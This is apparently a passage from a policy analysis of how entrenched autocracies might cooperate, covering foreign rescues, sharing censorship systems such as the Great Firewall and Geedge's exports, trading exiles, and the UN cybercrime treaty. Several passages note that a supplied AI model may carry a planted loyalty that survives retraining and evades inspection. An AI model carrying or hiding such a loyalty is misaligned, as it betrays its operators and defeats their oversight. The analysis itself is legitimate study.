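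The best precedent for a rescue between great powers dates from 1849, when the eighteen-year-old Austrian emperor, Franz Joseph, was losing to a revolution in Hungary and asked Tsar Nicholas I for help. Russia sent nearly 200,000 men, and the main Hungarian army surrendered to them that August. Cholera killed far more Russian soldiers than the Hungarians did. Nicholas took no territory. He intervened because he believed in monarchy, but also because he ruled much of Poland and Polish exiles were commanding Hungarian troops.

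Five years later Russia was at war with Britain and France. Austria threatened to join them and forced Russia to withdraw its army from what is now Romania. So one great power could save another's ruler, at least when the two shared a long border and part of that ruler's army was still loyal, but it could not count on his support later.

Nuclear weapons would make such a rescue much harder to repeat. Foreign troops could enter Russia or China safely only if whoever controlled the missiles had invited them, and during a coup rival factions might be fighting over that control.

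Equals can still help one another without sending troops. In June 1991 the mayor of Moscow secretly told the American ambassador, Jack Matlock, that hardliners were planning to remove Mikhail Gorbachev. Matlock warned Gorbachev, who did not take it seriously, and the coup came in August. Such a warning takes almost no effort, and a rival's intelligence service may be better placed to give one than the ruler's own, whose chief may be among the plotters, as the head of the KGB was in 1991. Great powers could also lend one another money or offer a fleeing ruler refuge. Refraining from helping the plotters would probably do more for a ruler, among equals, than sending troops would.

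### Would automated forces change this?

Automated forces would make some rescues easier. A government could send drones without having to justify its soldiers' deaths to the public, and it might station them in the client's country in advance so that they could respond to a raid as quick as the one on Caracas. Using drones might also lower the risk of a wider war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing perhaps 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But the risk would still be large if the rescuer's drones killed Americans, as Iran's have done. A great power would also hesitate to send its best machines abroad while it had rivals of its own.

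An entrenched ruler, though, would mostly not need rescuing from a crowd. His machines would suppress protests, as the Bahraini and Belarusian police did, and would not desert over low pay, as Assad's soldiers did. He would need rescuing only if an insider or a foreign intelligence service had turned the machines against him or switched them off. If he ruled a great power, a rescuer would then have to defeat one of the strongest automated armies in the world, possibly one backed by nuclear weapons, which would be difficult even with drones.

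The rescuer could instead try to repair the ruler's systems by sending engineers and clean copies of its own military AI. This would be faster than an invasion but much harder to distinguish from an occupation. Anyone could watch Russian transport planes leave Kazakhstan in January 2022, but nobody could be sure that foreign engineers had left nothing behind in the software that commands an army. A ruler might return to power and find that his forces now obeyed him only as long as another government allowed it.

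Weaker states can sometimes rely on a third power to deter a rescuer from taking them over. IFES suggests that China's influence in Central Asia helps make credible Russia's promise not to use a CSTO mission to take over a fellow member, because doing so would upset the balance between Moscow and Beijing. The same thing might restrain a great power that rescues another if there are three or more of them, but if there are only two, there would be no third power to object.

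Successions would be worse still. If two heirs each held some of the passwords and each asked for help, the rescuer would be choosing the next ruler, as Russia partly did when it backed Tokayev, and would have strong reason to choose the heir who offered more. A ruler who cared what happened after his death might therefore want rival powers to promise never to rescue anyone in his country, even his own son.

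## What control technology could they share?

Two great powers might share control technology even if they would never let each other's troops into their capitals. Weaker states already buy this technology from stronger ones. The best evidence on whether equals would share it comes from Russia and China, which both want tight control of the internet and have been discussing it with each other for a decade.

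### Two ways to control the internet

China began building its filter, known as the Great Firewall, when almost all traffic in and out of the country passed through a few gateways run by state companies. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026), a study of the underground services that get around the filter, lists its main techniques. When someone in Shanghai tries to open a banned website, their browser first asks for the site's numerical address, and the firewall can reply with a false one. If the browser already has the right address, the firewall can block traffic to it. The firewall can also read the site's name in the opening message of an encrypted connection and cut the connection. To catch tools that disguise traffic, it looks for suspicious patterns and then contacts the suspected server to see how it responds.

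Russia started with an open network and many private providers, and its security services mainly wanted to monitor communications. Under rules known as SORM, operators install interception equipment and store messages and connection records for the FSB, the domestic security service. Censorship was weaker because each provider enforced the government's blacklist itself. In 2018 the regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to block the messaging app Telegram, which kept moving to new IP addresses. Roskomnadzor blacklisted millions of addresses belonging to Amazon and other cloud companies before it gave up.

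A 2019 law took control of internet censorship in Russia away from the providers. Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026) explains that every provider must now install inspection boxes that only Roskomnadzor controls. The boxes identify types of traffic, so Roskomnadzor can slow a single app by any percentage. FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026) argues that this centralised equipment made possible the sharp rise in Russian censorship since 2022. But the boxes cannot always handle the volume of traffic, and blocked sites sometimes reappear. The government plans to multiply their capacity two and a half times by 2030.

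Russia has since added much blunter tools. Mobile internet shutdowns became widespread in the summer of 2025. Officials blame Ukrainian drones, but the shutdowns have reached Omsk in Siberia. Central Moscow lost mobile internet for nearly three weeks in March 2026. During a shutdown, phones can reach only the services on a government whitelist. Re: Russia, an analysis site, describes this as a move from blocking chosen sites to blocking everything except approved ones. The whitelist began with 57 websites in September 2025. By November 2026 it had more than 900 services, and the digital minister said it had almost reached its technical limit, according to Kommersant.

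The government has also throttled foreign-owned WhatsApp and the more popular Telegram to push people towards Max, a state-backed messenger modelled on China's WeChat. WhatsApp lost 9 million Russian users between January and February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). But even people who work for the state distrust Max. Mediazona reports that officials were buying separate phones for it, and that Russian army units in Ukraine had orders not to use it because it was insecure.

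Russia was still tightening its internet controls in late 2026. Pedler (2026), in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*, counts 80 internet disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October. The figures come from a company that sells a way around the blocks and so has some interest in a high number. In November, Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026) reported that Roskomnadzor had spent 2.27 billion roubles on a filter that uses machine learning.

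Russia still has good reason to want China's knowledge of filtering, because a government that could filter precisely would have less need to cut phone service in its own capital.

### What did the two regulators exchange?

Fang Binxing, the architect of the Great Firewall, came to Moscow in April 2016 for a forum on internet control. The Kremlin's internet adviser welcomed him warmly, according to Eurozine's *China*. Private meetings between Roskomnadzor and the Cyberspace Administration of China followed in 2017 and 2019. *Leaked Files Show China And Russia Sharing Tactics On Internet Control, Censorship*, published in 2023 by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, draws on notes and recordings of those meetings.

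In July 2017 the head of Roskomnadzor, Alexander Zharov, asked how China regulated bloggers, messaging apps and VPNs (services that hide which sites a person visits), and whether Russian specialists could study its system in China. The Chinese delegation asked how Russia monitored online discussion and how it had handled media coverage of the protests that the opposition politician Alexei Navalny organised that March. Two years later the Russians asked how to stop people getting around blocks and how China used AI to find banned material.

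RFE/RL found mostly requests. The files don't record whether the Russian specialists made their visit or what the Chinese replied about AI. Andrei Soldatov, a journalist who has written a history of the Russian internet, thinks the Russians learned something, because their more sophisticated system took shape soon afterwards. That is plausible, but the Telegram fiasco would have pushed Roskomnadzor towards inspection boxes anyway.

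The two sides were not very candid either. Zharov told his visitors that public support for Putin was around 89 per cent, while the state pollster's approval figure was about 81 per cent. He also said that enthusiasm for the protests would fade within days, but his own agency found that interest in the film that had set them off began to decline only in July, nearly four months after its release.

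In October 2019 the regulators signed an agreement on fighting "forbidden information". Roskomnadzor had said the agreement would have the status of an international treaty, according to a Reuters report in The Moscow Times. That December the Chinese regulator sent three letters asking Russia to block particular pages. One was a BBC story about a campaign to improve China's toilets, and another was a blog post, with fewer than 4,000 views, about a rumour that Xi Jinping had hurt his back. The links still worked in Russia when RFE/RL published its report more than three years later. If Roskomnadzor would not block an obscure blog post for a close partner, the agreement was worth little as a promise. By sending the letters, China also revealed to a foreign government which stories embarrassed Xi.

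Later contacts have been regular, but the public record shows little sharing of equipment. Greitens lists eight meetings or joint events between September 2022 and November 2024 at which China's top internal security officials met Russian counterparts, though some dates are uncertain. The only training she could find was a two-week course in China in 2019 for about ten Russian railway police.

As far as outsiders can tell, cooperation on AI between Russia and China has been mostly civilian. At the end of 2024, Putin ordered his government and Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that builds many of Russia's AI models, to work with China. In August 2026, Teraz.sk's *Rusko chce s Čínou spolupracovať v oblasti umelej inteligencie* (2026), a Slovak news agency report, described Russia as again seeking cooperation. In November, according to the Russian trade site ComNews, the two countries' finance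 ministers issued a joint statement that covered budgets and taxes and promised to develop the use of AI. The two governments could also be sharing police software in secret.

### How does a country buy a firewall?

China has shared far more with weaker states, and leaked files from Geedge Networks show how. Fang co-founded the company in 2018, and it works closely with MESA, a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) reports that activists published 572 gibibytes of internal files from both organizations in September 2025.

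Kazakhstan was Geedge's first foreign client, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). Ethiopia followed in about 2021, after war broke out in its Tigray region, and then Pakistan and Myanmar. InterSecLab, a research group that analysed the documents, found one more client government that it could not identify.

The best-documented sale is to Myanmar's military government, which seized power in 2021. Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) follows it from the first visit:

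1. In 2022 Geedge technicians surveyed the country's networks and server rooms, trained local staff and showed them how to block VPNs and limit YouTube. The pilot ran from June to November.
2. Geedge offered the transport and communications ministry hardware, software licences and a three-year warranty with monthly updates. After that the ministry was to pay for further support, including two Geedge engineers in the country.
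3. Telecoms companies put the equipment in their data centres. There were six companies in 2022 and at least 13 by 2024, with 26 data centres between them.
4. In each centre a device copies the traffic on the optical fibre. Geedge's boxes inspect and filter it, and other servers store the records.
5. Officials at two command centres, in Yangon and the capital Naypyidaw, set the rules for the whole country.

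The system can locate a person by linking her traffic to the nearest phone mast. Geedge also supplied a list of 55 apps to block first, including the secure messenger Signal.

Through this sale, a private company was giving Myanmar's rulers lasting help with regime security. This corrects Mokry's finding, from public sources, that China gave them arms but no such help. Tong and Cai (2025), in *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*, found no explicit state orders in the leak, but they note that Geedge and the state laboratory seem to develop their core software together.

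Clients choose what to censor, but Geedge controls the core system and updates it from China. Tong and Cai describe a shared database of VPN servers that Geedge compiles from all its clients' networks. If the police in Ethiopia expose a server, Pakistan can block it almost immediately. Each client therefore improves the product for the others, even if their governments have no contact.

### Who receives Chinese surveillance technology?

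Politics seems to affect who gets the technology, since Goldring and Greitens found that strategic partnership with China is the best predictor. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Martin Beraja and his co-authors, found that demand matters too. In international deals for facial recognition AI, autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. The paper found no such pattern in AI from the United States, or in other advanced technologies from China.

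Both findings would make sense if unrest leads governments to seek such tools and they turn to friendly countries for them. Neither finding proves that the imports keep rulers in power, since a government that expects trouble may buy cameras and hire more police in the same year. But if unrest is the main reason to buy, a ruler whose machines already protect him from revolt would need fewer of his neighbour's tools.

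Great powers also tend to become suppliers themselves. Russia appeared on maps of the Chinese company Huawei's city surveillance systems in 2013 and 2014. But Greitens points out that Russia has its own surveillance companies, which sell to some of the same countries as Chinese ones. Russia is therefore China's competitor as well as a possible customer.

### What would the supplier gain?

An older Oxford working paper, *The Worldwide Web of Chinese and Russian Information Controls*, divides the exporter's gains into political, economic and intelligence advantages. Kazakhstan or Myanmar may be willing to give China these advantages because they already depend on it in other ways. A great power that imported control technology from another would give the same advantages to a rival.

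The most obvious danger in using another country's control technology is a backdoor. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to well over a hundred governments, including Iran's, and they rigged many of the machines so they could read the messages. A company that maintains a country's firewall has little need for a backdoor, because its staff already have access. Global Voices reports that Geedge's staff in China manage clients' systems remotely, while Justice For Myanmar's experts think the management network in Myanmar is probably cut off from the internet. Both could be right, since arrangements may differ between clients and engineers can work on site where remote access is impossible. Either way, someone who works for Geedge has inside access. Walker notes in Just Security that Huawei employees reportedly helped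 Uganda's security services use spyware against the government's opponents. Staff who can do that could also spy on the ruler they are helping.

A seller can also gain the buyer's data. Global Voices reports that students at the MESA laboratory received data on the internet users of Geedge's clients. Sheffey and colleagues found supporting evidence in MESA's code archive, in the form of website lists that carry Geedge's code name for Ethiopia and seem to come from network taps. A record of who contacts whom would be very useful to a rival trying to recruit one of the few people with access to a ruler's machines.

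The supplier can also leave. Pakistan's first national filter used technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company that pulled out in 2023 under pressure from US sanctions policy. Geedge then replaced Sandvine, with some hardware and software from American and French companies, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025). Pakistan recovered because another supplier wanted the business. If only two or three powers made the best AI and all were in the cartel, a ruler whom one of them cut off might find no other supplier.

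A careless supplier can also expose its clients through no fault of their own. The leak put Geedge's source code and its clients' network plans on the public internet, where any intelligence service could search them for weaknesses.

Russian counter-intelligence has evidently thought about such dangers. In June 2025 *The New York Times* published details of an internal planning document in which an FSB department calls Chinese intelligence "the enemy" and accuses it of trying to recruit Russian officials and scientists. The document is undated, and the department does not decide what Putin does. But Soldatov told RFE/RL that by the mid-2010s parts of the intelligence services were already wary of letting China into Russia's domestic affairs, so the distrust has lasted through years of friendship between the two countries' leaders.

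The supplier also has reason to distrust the recipient, because sharing a system reveals how the supplier's own defences work. If Russian engineers had a working copy of the Great Firewall, they could practise on it until they found ways to get messages through, then use the same methods in China.

### Can the buyer protect itself?

One remedy is to build a domestic version. According to Meduza, Roskomnadzor's new filter uses a Russian-made model running on the agency's own computers, so no foreign company can read its data or turn it off. Russia's first law on large AI models, in force since September 2026, encourages domestic models more widely. It offers state support to developers that meet conditions on Russian ownership and keep data in the country, according to *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026).

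Relying on Russian models means accepting weaker technology. Kuteynikov and Popovets think Russia has few large models, and they cite an August report that Russian businesses were turning to Chinese ones. A model labelled Russian may also be built on a foreign one. In 2024 T-Bank, one of the country's main AI developers, released a model that its engineers had built on Qwen, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Running a foreign model on Russian computers stops the supplier from withdrawing it, but behaviour planted in the original might survive retraining.

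Inspecting the supplier's code has proved less reliable than it sounds. Britain made the most serious attempt. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre near Oxford where security-cleared staff, overseen by British intelligence, examined its telecoms equipment. In 2019 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance. Among other problems, the inspectors struggled to confirm that the code they had read was the code running in the network. A ruler could solve that problem by insisting on compiling the code himself, but he would still have to find any flaw the supplier had disguised as an ordinary mistake. An AI model contains hardly any code to read, and testing can easily miss a secret loyalty.

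Inspection is also dangerous for the seller. In 2016 the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise let a Russian testing firm examine the source code of ArcSight because it wanted permission to sell the program to the Russian state. The Pentagon used the same program to detect intruders in its networks. Reuters found no sign that Russia had used the review for an attack, but former US intelligence officials and outside experts worried that it could have.

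The third remedy is to share methods rather than systems, which is roughly what Roskomnadzor and the Chinese regulator were discussing. A Chinese engineer can explain which patterns reveal a VPN, and a Russian engineer can write his own detector and test it on Russian traffic. If the advice is bad, the detector won't work, but the Chinese will have gained no access to anything. However, advice that suits a country with a few state-run gateways is less useful to one with many providers, which may be one reason Russia still resorts to shutdowns.

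### What could rivals trade safely?

Whether the powers could share a technology depends on whether the receiver can check what he gets and whether the giver keeps any control over it afterwards. The ratings below are judgements and assume two great powers that still spy on each other.

| Item | Can the receiver check it? | Main danger | Safe between rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model laws, police courses, accounts of what worked | Mostly, by trying them | The giver hides its failures | Yes |
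| Lists of VPN servers and the patterns that reveal them | Yes, one entry at a time | The giver reveals what it can detect | Mostly |
| Methods for training surveillance AI | Yes, by training a model at home | The rival's other AI may improve too | For the receiver, yes |
| Source code that the receiver compiles | In part | Disguised flaws, and a lesson in evading the giver's own filter | Only for minor tools |
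| Ordinary chips and servers | Hardly | The supplier stops selling | Only with large stockpiles and a second source |
| A complete filter that the supplier maintains | Very little | Access, data and withdrawal | No |
| Trained AI for the police or the army | Hardly | A planted loyalty | No |

Rulers will not always choose the safe items. Russia bought most of its imported microelectronics from China in 2023 because it was fighting a war and had few other suppliers. A ruler who feared losing power next month might similarly accept a rival's complete system and worry about the engineers later, but an entrenched ruler is by definition not under that pressure.

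Control technology would therefore be a fairly weak thing to bargain with. A ruler could not accept the most helpful systems from a rival, and the methods he could accept are hard to take back if he breaks the deal. If China taught Russian engineers to recognise a VPN, for example, it could not withdraw that knowledge. The best candidate for a continuing trade is probably lists of VPN servers, which need regular updates because people who evade censorship keep moving to new servers. Either ruler could stop sending updates if the other cheated. But losing them would only be a nuisance to a government with its own engineers, and it would hardly stop a ruler who saw a real chance to bring his rival down.

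## Could they hand over each other's dissidents?

Rulers who are afraid to run each other's software could still exchange dissidents. A ruler who gets an exile back knows what he has received, and the government that handed her over no longer controls her. Many governments already help one another with transnational repression, the pursuit of critics abroad, so there is plenty of evidence on how such exchanges work.

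### Why would a secured ruler care about exiles?

A ruler with loyal machines has little to fear from an exile who calls for street protests, but much more from an engineer who left knowing how the machines take orders, because a foreign intelligence service would want to talk to her. Exiled relatives and former ministers are also dangerous, because a foreign state could back one of them as successor when the ruler dies. In February 2017 two women killed Kim Jong Nam, the exiled half-brother of North Korea's ruler, by smearing a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that he had been a CIA source. Exiled journalists matter less, though officials and heirs may read their work.

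A host government loses little by handing over most exiles. They usually can't vote there, and deporting one takes a few police officers and a seat on a plane. In the Daily Tribune's *Global Surge in 'Transnational Repression' Alarms Rights Group*, Yana Gorokhovskaia of Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, says immigration restrictions often keep exiles close to home, in what she calls authoritarian neighbourhoods. The host government therefore often has critics of its own abroad, and may want the favour returned.

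### How do governments get exiles back?

An extradition starts with a formal request that sets out the offence and some of the evidence. Judges in the host country usually check that the act is also a crime there (dual criminality) and that the charge is not political. A minister often makes the final decision. In November 2025, Thailand sent Y Quynh Bdap, who campaigned for the rights of Vietnam's Montagnard minority, back to Vietnam to face terrorism charges. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026) describe the case in *Collaboration and Resistance* and call the charges politically motivated.

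Deportation is quicker, because the host can treat the exile as a foreigner without papers and ignore the accusations against her. In February 2025 Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them in immigration detention for more than a decade. The men had gone on hunger strike, other countries had offered to take them, and the UN refugee agency had asked to see them. Thailand's deputy foreign minister said that returning them avoided "retaliation from China". Over the following months China promised money for Thai farming, vehicle manufacturing and data industries. The United States imposed visa bans on Thai officials, which Thailand evidently feared less than Chinese retaliation.

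A state may return dissidents even to a hostile government. According to an Iranian American legal group cited by Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, US immigration officers let Iranian consular staff visit detainees and urge them to go home. The United States then flew dozens of asylum seekers back to Iran, including people who had joined anti-government protests. One flight left in January 2026, about a month before the two countries went to war. The US government wanted fewer migrants and was not trying to help Iran's rulers, but the flights still returned some of their critics to them.

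Governments can also go through Interpol, which passes information between the police forces of 196 countries. A government can ask it to issue a Red Notice, a request to find a person and hold her for extradition. Interpol can't arrest anyone, so police in each country decide how to respond. Interpol's constitution bars political cases, but its reviewers generally presume that a member's request is reasonable. A task force of 45 people checks more than 10,000 Red Notices a year, about one per person per working day.

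Russia's record suggests that this is not enough. Interpol introduced extra checks on Russian requests after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but leaked documents reported by the BBC in January 2026 indicate that it still approved 90 per cent of them. Interpol removed about half of the Russian notices that people complained about. Those who complain probably have the best cases, so the share of all Russian notices that are political may be lower.

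The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation is a security club of ten states, including China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan. Its founders agreed in 2001 to fight separatism and extremism as well as terrorism. Members' security services now share a list of wanted people and banned groups through an office in Tashkent. A government that wants to return someone can point to the list and call the return counter-terrorism. *Understanding and Interrupting Modern Day Authoritarian Collaboration* (Cottiero, 2024) describes how organisations of this sort lend legitimacy to their members' crackdowns. The list works best against people all the members dislike. India and Pakistan still accuse each other of sheltering terrorists, despite belonging to the same club.

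Police forces can also deal with each other directly. Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz (2026), in *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements*, count more than 200 such agreements since 2006. A Strauss Center summary of the paper (2026) counts 170 bilateral and 35 multilateral agreements, with more than 74 countries. Most of them concern transnational crime, drugs and counter-terrorism, and much of the resulting work must be ordinary policing. The number of agreements doesn't show how many dissidents China has recovered. But an officer who already knows his foreign counterpart can ask him for an exile's address without going through a court.

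Some of the closest cooperation is undocumented. In November 2024 the Ugandan opposition politician Kizza Besigye vanished while visiting Nairobi for a book launch, and he is now on trial for treason in Uganda. Kenya denied involvement, then admitted six months later that its police had helped, citing the national interest and trade with Uganda. Cottiero reports that the Gulf monarchs also have secret, "cartel-like" arrangements. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, they wanted to punish citizens who criticised any of the region's monarchies, but a public treaty would have been embarrassing. Researchers inferred these arrangements from patterns in news events, so the details are uncertain. If the account is right, the arrangements are the closest thing to a working cartel over exiles, though the members are neighbours with similar enemies and none is a great power.

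### How often does it happen?

Freedom House recorded 126 incidents of transnational repression in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014. It has found at least 54 governments doing it. Detentions (49) and unlawful deportations (48) made up about three-quarters of the 2025 total, so the governments responsible usually relied on the host country's police or immigration service. More than half of the 2025 incidents (69) took place in Southeast Asia and East Africa.

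These counts are low because Freedom House includes only direct, physical incidents, not, for example, the hacking of an exile's phone. Immigration detention normally counts only if it ends in deportation or there is evidence that a foreign government asked for it. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan also left out people deported from the United States whose fate they could not establish, including any Iranians on those flights whom no one traced.

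Freedom House's *Mass Incidents Mark Dramatic Year of Transnational Repression* (2025) lists 160 incidents for 2024. The fall to 126 in 2025 is weak evidence that exiles are becoming safer, partly because one decision can change a year's total a great deal. If each of the 40 Uyghurs counts as a separate incident, Thailand's decision to deport them accounts for most of the unlawful deportations in 2025.

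### What does the UN cybercrime treaty cover?

Russia proposed a new treaty that could give governments another way to pursue exiles. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* traces it to July 2016, when Russia presented a draft at an FSB-sponsored meeting of intelligence chiefs in St Petersburg. Russia had refused to sign the older Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which 82 countries have joined, because it thought the convention infringed its sovereignty. In December 2019 the UN General Assembly backed a Russian resolution to draft a global treaty. Russia wanted the treaty to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but the other negotiators did not agree.

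The General Assembly adopted the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024, according to the UN's crime office, UNODC. It is not yet in force; under Article 65, it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reported on 4 December that 96 countries had signed and three had ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's page on the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. China, Russia, Britain and most EU countries have signed, but the United States has not. Russia's government plans to send the treaty to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations.

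Articles 7 to 17 of the text, which the Council of the European Union published as *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), list the acts that every member must outlaw:

- breaking into computer systems, intercepting private data, and damaging data or systems;
- trading in hacking tools or stolen passwords for those purposes;
- computer forgery, theft and fraud;
- child sexual abuse material, grooming, and sharing intimate images without consent;
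- laundering the proceeds of these crimes.

Criticising a government is not on the treaty's list of offences, but the duty to share electronic evidence covers much more than that list. Articles 35 and 40 extend it to any "serious crime", which Article 2 defines as any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. A government can therefore ask for evidence about offences that the treaty never mentions.

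Extradition is narrower, because Article 37 applies only to the offences in Articles 7 to 17, and normally only if the act is a crime in both countries. The host's own law and extradition treaties still apply, including their grounds for refusal. The host need not extradite if it has substantial grounds for believing the request is meant to punish someone for her political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or certain other characteristics. Article 40 has the same exception for requests for evidence.

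Article 6 adds that nobody may interpret the treaty as permitting the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression. In August 2024 Iran called a vote on deleting that paragraph and lost 102 to 23, with Russia and India voting for deletion. Walker and Oliveira's *The final call* (2024) reports that the last attempts to change the text all failed.

### Critics and defenders

Human Rights Watch is most worried about the four-year rule, because in many countries criticising the ruler, joining a protest or having a same-sex relationship can carry a sentence that long. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the treaty leaves most safeguards to national law, which may be weak, and that it could expose honest security researchers to prosecution. American businesses also opposed the treaty, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN member states sign cybercrime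 agreement despite industry, activist opposition* (2025). An industry group that includes Microsoft and Meta called it a surveillance treaty. The industry also worries about Article 28, which requires countries to let police order anyone who understands a computer system to provide the information needed to search it.

Governments that backed the text reply that they can refuse any request they consider political, and that earlier UN crime treaties had weaker human rights clauses. Walker and Oliveira found that many countries mainly wanted the treaty for access to electronic evidence. A fraud squad in Jakarta, for example, may need records from a server in a country that has no treaty with Indonesia. Agusman and Rosandry (2026), in *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, urge their country, which signed in September, to ratify before the law falls behind criminal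 syndicates.

The defenders seem right about hosts that want to refuse, and the critics are right about hosts that don't.

### One journalist's data

Suppose a Russian journalist flees abroad and reports on the war in Ukraine. Russian law punishes spreading "false information" about the army with up to 15 years in prison, so the offence easily passes the four-year test. Suppose too that the treaty is in force for both Russia and her host country. Russia could then seek her emails as follows.

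1. Russia contacts the host through a network that must operate day and night (Article 41). It asks the host to make her email provider preserve her data, and it can ask that nobody tell her (Article 42).
2. The host decides whether to preserve the data. It usually cannot refuse just because her reporting is legal there. It can refuse if the request threatens its sovereignty, security or other essential interests, if its own law would forbid such an order in a similar domestic case, or if it has substantial grounds for believing that Russia is after her for her opinions.
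3. If the host agrees, the provider keeps the data for at least 60 days, and Russia sends a formal request for the contents with a summary of the facts.
4. An authority that the host has chosen, often in its justice ministry, considers the request. It can use all the grounds in step 2, and it can now also refuse because her reporting is not a crime in the host country (Article 40). Nor does it have to send personal data abroad in breach of its own privacy law (Article 36).
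5. If the authority refuses, it must give Russia its reasons. If it agrees, Russia can ask it to keep the request secret, so the journalist may never learn of it.

The host's government decides at every step. Its courts may have a role, but Article 24 largely lets national law determine when a judge must review such an order. If the two governments already have a legal assistance treaty, its refusal rules normally replace those in step 4.

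No outside body has to approve the host's choice, and the treaty gives the journalist no international court to appeal to. Article 63 lets one government take another to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, but members can opt out, as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have.

Russia could not use the treaty to have a dissident extradited for "false information", since that is not one of the listed offences. It could instead accuse her of hacking, perhaps for publishing leaked documents. Hacking is a crime nearly everywhere, so the host country would have to decide whether the charge was really political.

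The treaty would therefore let willing autocracies cooperate, but it would not compel an unwilling government to surrender a critic or her data. The journalist would be in most danger from a host government that didn't care whether she was handed over, because cooperation is the default and an overworked official might approve a request labelled as a fraud case without asking who the suspect was. Her choice of email provider could also matter, because the treaty would give Russia no claim to data held in the United States unless Washington joined.

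Russia and China are already trying to widen the treaty through a supplementary agreement, called a protocol. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that Russia's draft would add extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content. It would also cover any other deliberate unlawful act online that causes substantial harm. China wants to outlaw deliberately spreading false information with AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Propp writes that a UN meeting in January will consider whether to negotiate a protocol.

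If two governments both made extremism a crime under such a protocol, neither could refuse the other's request on the ground that extremism was legal at home. Because Article 61 makes a protocol binding only on those who join it, autocracies could in effect form a smaller club inside the treaty. They would have to wait until the treaty had at least 60 members, the number Article 62 requires before its conference can consider adopting a protocol.

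### Would great powers trade exiles?

Great powers hardly need a UN treaty to hand over each other's dissidents. Russia and China have had an extradition treaty since the 1990s. Even rival dictatorships have handed over one another's enemies, as when the Soviet Union gave German communists to the Nazis. It is less clear that a great power would give up the exiles an entrenched ruler most wants, since those are the people its own spies find most useful.

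Great powers have given asylum to some of each other's fugitives but not others. Russia gave Edward Snowden asylum in 2013 and citizenship in 2022, although the United States wanted to try him for espionage. But in February 2012, Wang Lijun, a Chinese police chief who had fallen out with the powerful politician Bo Xilai, took refuge in the American consulate in Chengdu. He left after about a day, and Chinese officials took him to Beijing. American officials said he had left by choice, but they had not given him asylum. Xi Jinping, who was about to become China's leader, was due in Washington the following week. The United States may have decided that protecting one insider who had already told his story was not worth a crisis with China.

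Trading exiles has one advantage over trading control technology, which is that new people keep fleeing. A ruler cannot take back a person he has handed over, but he can punish the other ruler for cheating by protecting the next exiles who arrive. The threat is fairly weak, because most exiles can do little harm to the ruler they fled. It is also lopsided if far more people flee one country than the other.

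AI would make the trade less valuable still by letting rulers watch exiles without the host's help. The Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy* cites an assessment that at least 74 countries bought commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023, and that governments are likely to use generative AI against exiles. A ruler with good models could read an exiled journalist's messages and imitate her friends, and would need the host only to arrest her.

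A ruler would care enormously about the arrest of an engineer who knew how to disable his army. But a rival who held her could learn what she knew before deciding whether to send her back, and the ruler would have to assume the rival had done so. Entrenched great powers would probably return one another's journalists and activists fairly readily, but keep most such engineers.

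## Could the power to subvert each other enforce non-interference?

Entrenched great powers have little they could safely give one another, but each could offer to stop harming the others. No court would enforce a non-interference bargain, so it would depend on each ruler's fear of retaliation.

Nuclear deterrence also depends on fear of retaliation, and it works partly because a nuclear attack is obvious. Satellites detect a missile launch within minutes, there is usually little doubt who fired, and the damage is enormous. Subversion, by contrast, is deniable, takes months or years, and often fails.

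The power to subvert a rival is also hard to demonstrate. A government can test one bomb in front of its rivals and still have the rest, but if it reveals a flaw in a rival's command network, the rival will fix it. Each ruler therefore has to guess what the other could do to him, and a software update may remove the secret access he is counting on for retaliation.

### How much do great powers subvert each other?

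Jill Kastner and William Wohlforth's *A Measure Short of War* is a history of great powers undermining one another from within. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review, they define subversion as any "hostile, unwanted action" inside a rival's borders. Oxford University Press' post about the book, *Subversion* (2025), notes that most of what we know about subversion comes from the Cold War and concerns big powers manipulating small ones.

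Wohlforth had already explained the pattern between equals in *Realism and great power subversion* (2020), using Soviet and American cases from the mid-twentieth century. Great powers subvert each other comparatively little when they are not at war, and much more once they are fighting. They treat weaker countries worst, with more frequent, larger and more violent operations. He thinks a simple weighing of benefits and drawbacks explains all of this.

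Fear of retaliation would produce that pattern, since weak countries can't retaliate much and countries already at war have little further retaliation to fear. But great powers are also harder to subvert, which would produce the same pattern. The record therefore gives only modest support to the idea that mutual threats deter subversion.

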